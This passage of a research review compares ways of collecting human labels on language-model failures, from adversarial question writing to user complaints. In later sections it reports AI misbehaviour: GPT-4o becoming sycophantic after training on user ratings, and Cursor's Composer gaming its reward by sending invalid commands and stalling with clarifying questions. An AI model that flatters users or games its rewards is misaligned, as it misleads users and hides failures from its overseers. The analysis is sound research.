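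## Experiments with human annotators

Annotators choose where to look for a model's mistakes, and they may disagree with each other when comparing two answers. The two experiments with human annotators that test the strong claim most directly are several years old, but they are better designed than most later studies.

### Paying people to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write inputs that they hope a model will get wrong. They see its answer immediately and try something else if it's right. They also record the correct answer, so each input the model gets wrong gives the developers both a failure and its correction.

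*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with ordinary data collection in a randomised trial of 741 workers. Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text. One group tried to fool BERT, an early language model from Google, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a slightly more accurate model, and a control group wrote questions without a model. All three groups worked from the same passages for a basic pay of 75 cents per passage, and each question that fooled a model earned another 15 cents.

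Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, from which the team built matched datasets. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, one dataset got those two, another got two picked at random from all five, and the third got two picked at random from the control group's questions on that passage. Each dataset had about 11,300 training questions, and the team built a similar trio for ELECTRA. The datasets in each trio therefore had the same passages and the same number of labels. Workers were assigned to the groups at random.

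The table gives the average share of test questions that BERT answered with exactly the right words after the team added each dataset to its original training questions. The adversarial tests came from an earlier project in which people had tried to fool three models. The other twelve tests covered subjects such as biomedicine, news and trivia, and only one of them contained questions that people had written adversarially.

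| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original 23,100 only | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 22.7% | 29.3% |
| Plus random questions from the group trying to fool BERT | 23.8% | 33.6% |
| Plus questions written without a model | 19.1% | 35.4% |

Training BERT on questions it had failed improved its results on adversarial tests more than training it on ordinary questions did, but improved its results less on almost all other tests. When the team trained BERT on the new questions alone, the ordinary ones led to significantly better results on nine of the twelve broader tests, by more than ten percentage points on six of those. This is direct evidence against the claim that labels on a model's failures always improve it more than other labels do.

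The team also trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, which averaged 46.6% on the twelve tests after training on the original questions. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's average to 42.2%, while adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%. On the adversarial tests, however, the questions that had fooled BERT still helped RoBERTa far more than ordinary questions did.

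The mix of questions may explain why. In a sample of 1,130 questions from the control group, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". In a sample of 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, only 50 and 159 did. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so people who were paid when it failed had little reason to keep asking about them. They wrote more questions that needed arithmetic. The resulting training set has relatively few of the everyday questions that make up most tests. Importance weighting can't easily correct this sampling bias, because nobody knows the probability that a worker would think of a given question.

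Training on questions that fooled BERT also gave worse results than training on a random sample of the same writers' questions, on both kinds of test. One possible reason is that filtering for failures also collects bad labels. Suppose 5% of all questions are labeled with a wrong answer, and the model is marked wrong on every one of them because it answers correctly. If it also fails 20% of the correctly labeled questions, bad labels make up about 21% of its apparent failures. Some wrong labels probably remained in the data, because other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions in each batch. The team discarded a writer's work only if at least 20% of the checked questions failed. The experiment can't separate the effect of bad labels from that of the narrower choice of subjects.

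### Twenty rounds against an improving model

Kaushik and colleagues ran one round against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. A fixed model keeps the same weaknesses, so workers can exploit the same trick repeatedly. If developers retrain the model after every round, old tricks stop working and workers have to find new ones.

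Workers in this experiment read a paragraph and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't, and the model had to tell which. The team compared three arms over 20 rounds. In one, workers wrote without a model. In another, they tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model. In the third, they tried to fool one that the team retrained after each round on all the data collected so far in that arm. Each arm produced 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total.

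At least three other workers then labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. The team kept the statement if all three agreed or, when they split, if four out of five agreed. Writers earned a bonus for fooling the model only if their statement passed this check. Between 6,900 and 7,700 statements passed in each arm, and slightly more of the adversarial ones failed.

For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without a model to beat, and the team dropped 21 with unclear labels. The model trained on data collected against an improving model got 84.4% right. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter got about 79% right. Individual crowd workers averaged 93.2%. Training on data collected against the unchanging model also gave better results than training on ordinary statements,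 but by a smaller margin.

Ordinary data was ahead for the first four rounds because it improved the model quickly, but its benefit then levelled off while adversarial data kept helping. Overall, statements written against the improving model were longer, had more varied wording and contained fewer clues to their labels. In the last round, a worker without a model wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while a worker facing the improved model fooled it by writing that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. Both statements follow from the paragraph, but the second takes more working out.

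The adversarial statements were more varied, but workers took longer to write and check them, so each cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues judge from the learning curves that a small adversarial dataset was still better value than a large ordinary one. That judgement holds only after enough rounds, because ordinary data was cheaper and better at the start.

### How the two results fit together

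Wallace and colleagues trained on less adversarial data than Kaushik and colleagues, but concentrated it on far fewer passages. They used fewer than 7,000 statements about ten paragraphs, or about 700 per paragraph. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT datasets had 11,300 questions about more than 3,400 passages, or about three per passage. After several hundred statements about one paragraph, writers who don't have to fool the model are mostly repeating themselves, while those who do are more likely to find something new.

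Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on the same paragraphs used in training. All three arms did about as well as the starting model on two established tests that used other texts. The result therefore shows that training on failures can fix a model's remaining weaknesses in a narrow area, but it doesn't overturn Kaushik and colleagues' finding about broader tests.

Retraining the opponent explains only part of the gain, because training on statements written against the unchanging model also eventually worked better than training on ordinary ones. More thorough label checks may have contributed. If three people must agree with a writer's label, a careless mistake is much less likely to be recorded as a model failure. Neither experiment varied label checking alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

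Some of the benefit also depended on the model that workers had been trying to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the final datasets, it scored 83.1% with ordinary statements, 84.6% with statements written against the unchanging model and 85.8% with statements written against the improving one. The last dataset cut ALBERT's errors by about 16% relative to ordinary data, compared with 26% for RoBERTa. In this experiment, failures collected from one model still helped a better one, but by less.

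The percentages from these experiments won't carry over to current assistants. BERT and similar models picked out a phrase or chose between two labels, so a worker could recognise a failure at a glance. A current assistant writes long answers and makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its failures take longer to find and are harder to confirm. Ordinary examples will plausibly still help most at first, and failures will help later, when people check the labels and keep finding new kinds of mistake.

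### Repairing faulty programs

Some experiments ask people to write difficult questions that expose a model's failures, while others ask them to explain or repair outputs that a model has already got wrong. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, critiques of faulty programs raised a model's success rate from 22% to 36%. The experiment also included several comparisons that help to separate the value of a critique from that of a correction.

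The model, CodeGen, wrote 30 programs for each of 974 basic programming tasks. On 321 tasks, none of the 30 programs passed the tests. For each of these tasks, an annotator picked one failed program that looked easy to fix, described what was wrong with it and corrected it with as few changes as possible. The team kept 195 of these examples after removing those with incorrect feedback or repairs that changed too much of the program.

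The researchers used 44 of the tasks to train a second copy of CodeGen to revise programs according to a person's critique. This copy then made 30 attempts to fix each of 128 other failed programs, and produced at least one working version for 61% of them. This gave the researchers 78 repaired programs for training the original model.

The table shows how well that model then did on 100 tasks set aside for testing. For the success rate over ten attempts, a task counts as solved if any of the ten programs works. OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the repairs in the last two rows, after seeing one or two examples.

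| Training data | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions from the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| People's own corrections | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs by the reviser from people's critiques | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and repairs, one example | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and repairs, two examples | 25% | 59% |

Training on people's corrections produced a success rate 11 points higher on one attempt than training on the reference solutions, although both datasets gave the model a correct program for the same failed tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the reference solutions were less like what the model would write. A minimal correction keeps most of the model's own program and changes only the part that doesn't work, so the model has less to relearn. The result is evidence for correcting a model's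 output rather than replacing it with someone else's answer.

Repairs made from critiques did slightly better than people's own corrections, but the three-point difference on 100 tasks could be noise. The content of the critiques clearly mattered. Before it was trained to revise programs, CodeGen repaired 13.8% of the programs within ten attempts when given the right critique and 4.0% when given a critique of a different program.

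Critiques from InstructGPT were less accurate and relevant than human ones and covered fewer of the bugs. Using them on up to 200 tasks didn't match the result from 122 pieces of human feedback. But the experiment replaced the reviser as well as the people writing critiques, so it didn't isolate the effect of the critiques. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved, and current models are much better programmers than InstructGPT. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a person or a strong model would write the better critique now.

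The experiment covered only failed programs and was skewed toward fixable ones. People picked programs that looked easy to repair, and training used only those the reviser fixed. The reviser's success rate fell as the number of bugs rose. Badly broken programs might have taught the model much less for the same effort.

The same team also tried critiques on summarisation, where it didn't look for failures. Annotators read up to 5,000 Reddit posts, compared two model-written summaries of each, criticised a third summary and wrote an ideal one. Training on summaries revised according to the critiques worked at least as well as training on the summaries the annotators wrote, at every dataset size. Combining the critiques with the comparisons gave the best results. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to choose among several summaries from the improved model, which brought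 the quality close to that of human-written summaries.

### Corrections against verdicts

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) compares revisions with ordinary rankings more directly. Annotators comment on particular passages of a Llama model's answer, and a sequence of revisions then improves it.

Each revision forms a preference pair with the version before it, so an answer revised four times yields four pairs. Other models in the study learned from people's rankings of two separate Llama answers to the same prompt.

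Feedback on passages produced better models than the rankings did, and it took annotators little extra effort. Getting several training pairs out of each answer may explain some of the advantage, but not all of it, because pairing only the original answer with its final revision also produced a large improvement.

The human evidence for this ranking of methods is limited. Four people made 263 comparisons between seven models on 40 prompts, or about a dozen for each of the 21 pairs of models. An automatic judge made another 2,898 comparisons, or 138 per pair, but including them makes the result depend partly on how that judge rates answers. The study also didn't concentrate on failures. It supports asking people what is wrong with an answer rather than which of two answers is better, whichever answers a team reviews.

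An answer and its revision make a good training pair, probably because of how DPO compares them. Suppose the two share their first 100 words and differ in the next ten. The model gives the first 100 words the same probability in both, so they cancel when DPO subtracts one log-ratio from the other. Training then acts only on the changed words and whatever follows them. Two independently written answers may differ from the first word, and the annotator's verdict doesn't identify which differences mattered.

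Plain imitation lacks this cancellation, which caused trouble when Wang and colleagues trained a model on the human edits in HelpSteer3. The model was given an answer and people's feedback on it, and was trained to write the edited version. In a substantial fraction of cases, it copied the original answer instead. The human editors never did this, but they left most of the words unchanged. If an edit changes 20 words out of 400, a model that copies the original still gets about 95% of the words right, and imitation gives each word equal weight.

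The team responded by training another model to tell good edits from bad ones. The bad examples included unchanged copies of the original answer and edits by people who ignored the feedback and changed what they personally disliked. A model has to see the original answer to copy it, so one that learns to write corrected answers directly from the prompt can't use this shortcut. But most of that model's training would still go into words it was already likely to write.

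### Stored human labels as an answer key

Collecting new labels for every selection rule is expensive, so some researchers hide the labels in an existing dataset and reveal each one only when a method selects that example. This lets them compare targeted and random labelling on the same judgements. However, the annotators made those judgements long before anyone chose which ones to use.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, took this approach at Microsoft. They used 161,000 pairs of assistant answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Their method looks for pairs that an AI labeller has probably got wrong:

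1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on those choices.
3. For each pair, it subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one, and sorts the pairs by this gap.
4. Pairs with a large positive gap keep GPT-4o's label. Where the gap is most negative, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. People label pairs from the doubtful region just above those automatic reversals.
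6. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, then repeats the process.

A large negative gap means that GPT-4o's choice breaks a pattern the reward model has learned from most of GPT-4o's choices. For example, if GPT-4o usually chooses concise summaries but picked a rambling one, it may have made a mistake. The reward model can find such mistakes only if GPT-4o is right most of the time. If GPT-4o's choices consistently differ from what people want, the reward model will learn the same errors and won't flag them.

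Unlike selection by entropy, the method picks pairs for human review that GPT-4o has probably labeled wrong. It skips pairs in the middle of the ranking, where GPT-4o's label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. It also discards many of the less certain AI labels, so training excludes some of the pairs that humans don't review. The method counts each human label four times.

Running the process on a random quarter of each dataset worked best. On the assistant answers, the reward model's agreement with the answer key rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the full dataset. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels for 7%. The team then had these reward models relabel the whole dataset and trained a language model on it with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the trained model to the starting model.

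| Source of labels | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for everything | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels covering 6–7% of the data did slightly better than full annotation and clearly better than the same number of random labels. Two features of the design weaken this evidence for targeting.

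Besides choosing which pairs people label, the method gives human labels four times the weight and removes doubtful AI labels. The random baseline did neither and only mixed its human labels into GPT-4o's. When Xu and colleagues switched off those two steps in their own method, five rounds of targeted labels raised agreement on the assistant answers only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the complete method. On summaries, agreement rose from 74.7% to 76.0%, compared with 83.7%. These runs started from labels by the smaller GPT-4o mini, so they aren't directly comparable with the main results. But they show that choosing the right pairs helped very little when many wrong AI labels outweighed them. Random human labels might also have done much better with the same weighting and cleaning.

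The answer key is a bigger problem. The original human labels contain many mistakes, so before the experiment the team trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels on assistant answers and 20% of those on summaries. Every label in the key therefore matched the preference of the reward model, which in effect replaced the human labellers.

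Xu and colleagues cleaned the labels partly because a language model trained on the cleaned set beat its starting point 55.7% of the time on assistant answers, against 51.0% with the original labels. They also explain that human mistakes would otherwise mix with the difficult pairs their method selects and could spread through later rounds. A team using real annotators would face this problem. Xu and colleagues argue that people would make fewer mistakes with a lighter workload, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The 6–7% figure is best treated as what targeting can achieve with very consistent labels.

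### When annotators disagree

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested ways of selecting which comparisons to label, using both simulated and real preferences. Their reward models learned to judge short clips of simulated movement, such as a robot walking, a hand twirling a pen or an object moving through a maze. For each of the 12 tasks, a learner started with eight labelled comparisons and could request 60 more from a large pool.

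The researchers tried five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Each had a random version and an active version that chose comparisons using the mutual-information rule of Houlsby and colleagues.

With simulated labels, the active version did significantly better in three of the five cases. The gain for the method that Zhou and Biyik propose was too small to be conclusive, and one method did slightly worse. The simulated annotator preferred the worse clip in roughly 5–15% of comparisons, but it always judged by the same standard and made its mistakes mostly when the two clips were nearly equally good.

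The researchers then replaced these labels with preferences that another team had crowdsourced. None of the five active versions beat its random version, and none of the reward models predicted people's choices well. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the labels came from many people with different preferences. Their reward models assume a single annotator, so they treat a disagreement between two people as noise or as evidence that their current estimate is wrong. A rule that chooses comparisons by their expected effect on that estimate can't work well if the estimate has no single right value.

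This null result has limits too. Sixty labels may be too few to learn from a crowd by any method, and the team repeated the crowd experiment five times per task, compared with twelve for the main experiment. The reward models were also tiny, with two layers of 64 units. The learner chose comparisons by uncertainty and didn't look for known failures. The experiment shows that an advantage measured with simulated preferences can disappear when people supply the labels, but not which feature of human labelling removed it.

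Even with simulated labels, the gains in predicting preferences didn't lead to better behaviour. Agents trained with the reward models performed about equally well under random and active selection.

Human verdicts can be far noisier than the simulated ones in these experiments. In *ATune* (2026), a study of automatic photo editing, 157 people gave 9,253 answers about which of two edits of a photograph looked better. Excluding ties, one person's choice matched the majority of the other raters on the same pair 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues found 70% agreement between annotators on selected pairs of summaries.

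Suppose a team wants to know which of two edits most people prefer, and initially considers both answers equally likely. A label that matches the majority 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information about the answer, while one that matches it 67.3% of the time provides only about 0.09 bits. Even with five independent raters who each match the majority 67.3% of the time, the team would get the wrong answer for about one pair in five. Real raters share some biases, so extra labels help less than this calculation suggests.

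Replacing the raters with a model doesn't reliably solve the problem. *ATune* also compared its edits with those of two older methods, using those methods' own test photographs. Eight of nine automatic judges preferred the new edits, but people gave them only 46.3% of the votes. A developer who had used those judges in place of human raters would have received consistent labels that contradicted the human vote.

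## Evidence from deployed systems: what users' complaints teach

People who use a model for real work run into its failures, and some of them react. The developer gets these reactions almost for free, and they are about the deployed model's own outputs on tasks that users bring to it. But a reaction doesn't always indicate a failure, and many give little information about what went wrong.

### What users leave behind

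Most signs of displeasure are verdicts, such as a thumbs-down or a rejected line of code, which rate an output without giving a reason. An abandoned session is weaker evidence, because people also leave when they have what they need. A rephrased request suggests that the first answer missed the point, and the new wording may show what the user wanted. A written complaint can be a bare verdict ("that's wrong") or a critique that explains the problem. An edit to the model's code or prose contains a correction, because it supplies the version the user wanted.

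Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, counted users' written reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare language models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations with more than one user message. After dropping those that were offensive or not in English, they found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

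| What the user did | Cases | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 | An implied verdict, perhaps with a clearer request |
| Asked for something the answer had left out | 24 | A hint at what was missing |
| Said the answer was wrong and how to fix it | 18 | A critique or a correction |
| Said only that the answer was wrong | 13 | A verdict |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 | A verdict |

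Fewer than a fifth of these messages explained how to fix the answer. In a set of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think people give more feedback to newer models because the conversations feel more natural, although the two datasets also came from different settings.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the publication of their conversations. More than half of the labelled messages contained feedback, little of it positive. The LMSYS conversations inflate that rate because they came from a set already known to contain feedback. The rate also leaves out conversations that ended after one user message and one reply, which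 made up 63% of the WildChat sample that Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*.

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a language model has to find the feedback. The model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages in their test conversations, of which 58 (43%) were correct, and it found 58% of the real feedback. One of its errors was to treat "Can I make you on my own computer?" as a request for clarification, when the user had probably moved on to a new question. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini on their fully labelled conversations. It was correct for 61% of the messages it flagged but found only 36% of the feedback. Current models would probably do better, though even two of the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a message was feedback.

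### Training on complaints

Praise was a questionable guide to good answers. In both WildChat and LMSYS, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests that led to praise with 1,000 random ones. Those that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both datasets. They were also the clearest and most demanding in WildChat, but the poorest in LMSYS. Many of the LMSYS users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and praised it when it did. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones. Complaints were not linked to refusals, which made up less than 3% of the answers in every group.

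The team then tested whether complaints lead to better training data than random selection. From each dataset, they took 20,000 conversations in which the user had complained and 20,000 chosen at random. GPT-4o-mini wrote a fresh answer to each request without seeing the old answer or the complaint. For a third training set, it saw both and wrote an answer that addressed the complaint. The team fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set.

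The table shows average scores over five training runs. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and the WildBench sample has 500 longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the responses to both.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
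| LMSYS: requests that led to complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: same, with answers that used the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: same, with answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Choosing requests that had led to complaints, with fresh answers, helped Vicuna on MT-Bench and hurt Mistral by about as much. It never helped on WildBench, where three of the four differences were tiny, but Mistral did 4.5 points worse with the WildChat complaints than with random requests. This is further evidence against the strong claim for targeted labelling, and it comes from ordinary users rather than people paid to find errors.

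The test is imperfect because users were complaining about the models in the logs, not Vicuna-7B or Mistral, which may have handled some of those requests well. The automatic detector also made many mistakes, and the random sets included some conversations with complaints.

Using the content of the complaints raised three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered every WildBench score, in one case by 20 points. The way the team used the complaints may partly explain the drop. They trained the model to respond to the original request with the answer revised after the complaint. If a user asks for a plot and then wants the y-axis labelled, the revised answer will suit most people who ask for plots. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Training on that revision would teach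 the model to give vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them. When the researchers had a model sort real complaints, it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

Using reactions only to mark answers as good or bad did not work reliably either. Liu and colleagues trained the same two models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. With LMSYS data, Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed the same and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

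The 2024 study had been more encouraging. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the same Mistral model on about 8,400 praised answers, and three automatic judges preferred the result to the untrained model 70%, 72% and 78% of the time. But training on the same number of random conversations gave 64%, 68% and 75%, so most of the gain came from training on conversations of any kind. Further training that also used complaints raised the figures to 74%, 75% and 79%, but the study did not repeat that training with random examples in place of the complaints.

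### Faults that model judges overlook

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, by the researchers who ran the 2024 study, examines their suspicion that complaints looked unhelpful partly because models were judging the results. They took answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant a small fault in each. They did this in four ways, producing 2,000 faulty answers. In one case, the model removed a condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so it would delete every account.

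A second model then revised each answer, with or without simulated user feedback. A judge with knowledge of the fault checked whether the revision had fixed it.

| What the revising model saw | Faults fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Faults fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

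A verdict without an explanation helped about a third as much as a full explanation, although the two middle rows come from a smaller sample. The weaker model gained far more from feedback because it missed more faults on its own.

Feedback also raised the success rate on 1,000 real complaints, from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because a revision counted as a success if it did what the user had asked, which favours a model that has read the complaint even when the user is mistaken. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the judge on the real complaints, though they agreed strongly on the planted faults.

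The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which of two revisions was better without seeing the feedback. For the planted faults, it picked Gemini 3 Flash's revisions made without feedback 38% of the time and those made with feedback 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. Picking the revision made without feedback was sometimes reasonable, because both may have fixed the fault and that one may have been better in other ways. But in the 205 cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge picked it just 55% of the time. In the equivalent cases with real complaints, it picked that revision 34% of the time.

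The study offers two explanations. First, a fault that one model misses when revising is often hard for a similar model to notice when judging. Gemini 3 Flash, judging Qwen's revisions, chose correctly 88% of the time for faults it could fix unaided and 72% of the time for faults it needed feedback to fix. Second, models that received no feedback made more changes to style and formatting, which the judge tended to reward.

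However, the study's title overstates the problem. The judge preferred the original answer to its faulty copy at least 96.6% of the time for every type of fault, so it could usually detect the fault when nothing else differed. It was much less reliable when the two revisions also differed in other ways.

This bias may explain some of Liu and colleagues' poor results with answers that used the complaint, since GPT-4 graded both of their tests. It can't readily explain why requests that led to complaints did no better than random ones, because GPT-4o-mini answered both sets of requests without any feedback. The newer study revised individual answers but did not train a model on them, so it doesn't show how much training on complaints would help.

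### Displeasure is not error

People can dislike a correct answer. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 30 of an assistant's 100 wrong answers, and to 45 of its 900 right answers because they had hoped to hear something else. Then 60% of the thumbs-downs are for right answers, and training on them will make the model less likely to tell people things they don't want to hear. Users may also give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that agrees with them.

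User ratings helped make GPT-4o excessively agreeable after an April 2025 update, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal, alongside changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering users.

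Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good too. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after beginning the rollback, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

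OpenAI did not report a test of the rating signal by itself, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the signal caused. The company still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But even if most thumbs-downs mark real errors, the rest can push a model towards flattery if they share a cause, such as users' dislike of being contradicted.

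Meta ran a more controlled test of a different reaction, the heart emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would get a heart from the user. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, and the team labelled the rest as negative examples, including good answers that got no reaction. The team then trained three versions of a language model, giving this reward no weight, a little weight or more weight, and randomly assigned users to them.

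The two versions trained for heart reactions received 9.7% and 28% more of them than the version without that training. But their scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and their tone became more bubbly. When the model was trained too hard for hearts, it added farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Because of random assignment, this is good evidence that training on a reaction produces more of it, but it doesn't show that the answers improved.

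Users can even approve of conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that conversations in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

### A coding assistant that retrains every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, trains on its users' reactions continually. Its first such system was Tab, which suggests the next change as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user has a probability p of accepting a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

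0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor released each new version to users and collected data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours, because this kind of training needs on-policy data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly become better at withholding suggestions they would have rejected.

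Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for programmers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company gathers billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users.

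Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples where the model sent a tool an invalid command. The model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses that included edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

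Cursor's results are evidence that fresh reactions from users can improve a product, but they do not show that labels on failures are more useful than other labels. The company trained on successes as well as failures, and its A/B test did not include a model trained on a random sample of outputs that people had reviewed. Its rewards also left out users' corrections. When a programmer replaces a rejected edit with their own code, the reward records only that the edit failed.

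### Who complains and who doesn't

Users may not complain about most failures. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found them in 62,557. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those conversations and clearly signalled one in 12%. The remaining 9% were mixed. Even when the user sent more than one message, half of the failures drew no overt sign.

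The most common pattern was a conversation that ended abruptly. Other patterns included plausible answers to a different question from the one the user meant, and confident wrong answers that the user accepted. Some of the abrupt endings may not have been failures, since satisfied users also leave without comment. The researchers checked the labels mainly by comparing two AI models, which agreed on 94% of conversations but could make the same mistakes.

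When newer models answered 2,000 of the same requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But each of these conversations had only one user message, so users had no chance to complain.

Complaints also come disproportionately from certain people and tasks. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that the code doesn't work. In creative writing, the model more often misunderstood what the user wanted without either side noting it. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) rated how skilfully people used the model in about 21,000 conversations. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least skilled, the figures were 24% and 12%.

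Conversations with the most fluent users were therefore less than three times as likely to contain a failure, but about 13 times as likely to contain a visible one. These users also brought harder tasks, so a model trained on complaints would learn mostly from demanding work by skilled people. But part of the gap comes from how fluency was defined, because the AI model that rated it counted questioning an AI's answers as a sign of skill.

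Some users discover an error only after they have left the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* notes that someone may act on a model's advice, regret it and never return to say so. A developer who reads only complaints will miss these cases.

Logs of complaints also lack a comparison group. Conversations with complaints differ from the rest in their users, tasks and length, so a model that improves after training on them might have improved as much with other data. To isolate the value of complaints, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on them and another on an equal number of labelled answers drawn at random from all conversations, including those of users who never complained. The reviewers labelling the random sample would have to catch errors that those users missed.

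## What it costs to review weak outputs

To find failures users don't report, someone has to read outputs that may well be fine, and the reading can take much longer than the labelling.

### The price of one correction

Suppose a model fails on a share f of its outputs. A reviewer takes r minutes to read an output, notices a share d of the failures and needs c minutes to correct each one. Catching one failure means reading 1/(fd) outputs on average, so the number of minutes per correction is

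r/(fd) + c

The table uses r = 2, d = 0.8 and c = 10. The last column compares the result with writing demonstrations from scratch at 15 minutes each.

| Failure rate | Outputs read per failure caught | Minutes per correction | Demonstrations written in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.5 | 135 | 9 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 22.5 | 1.5 |
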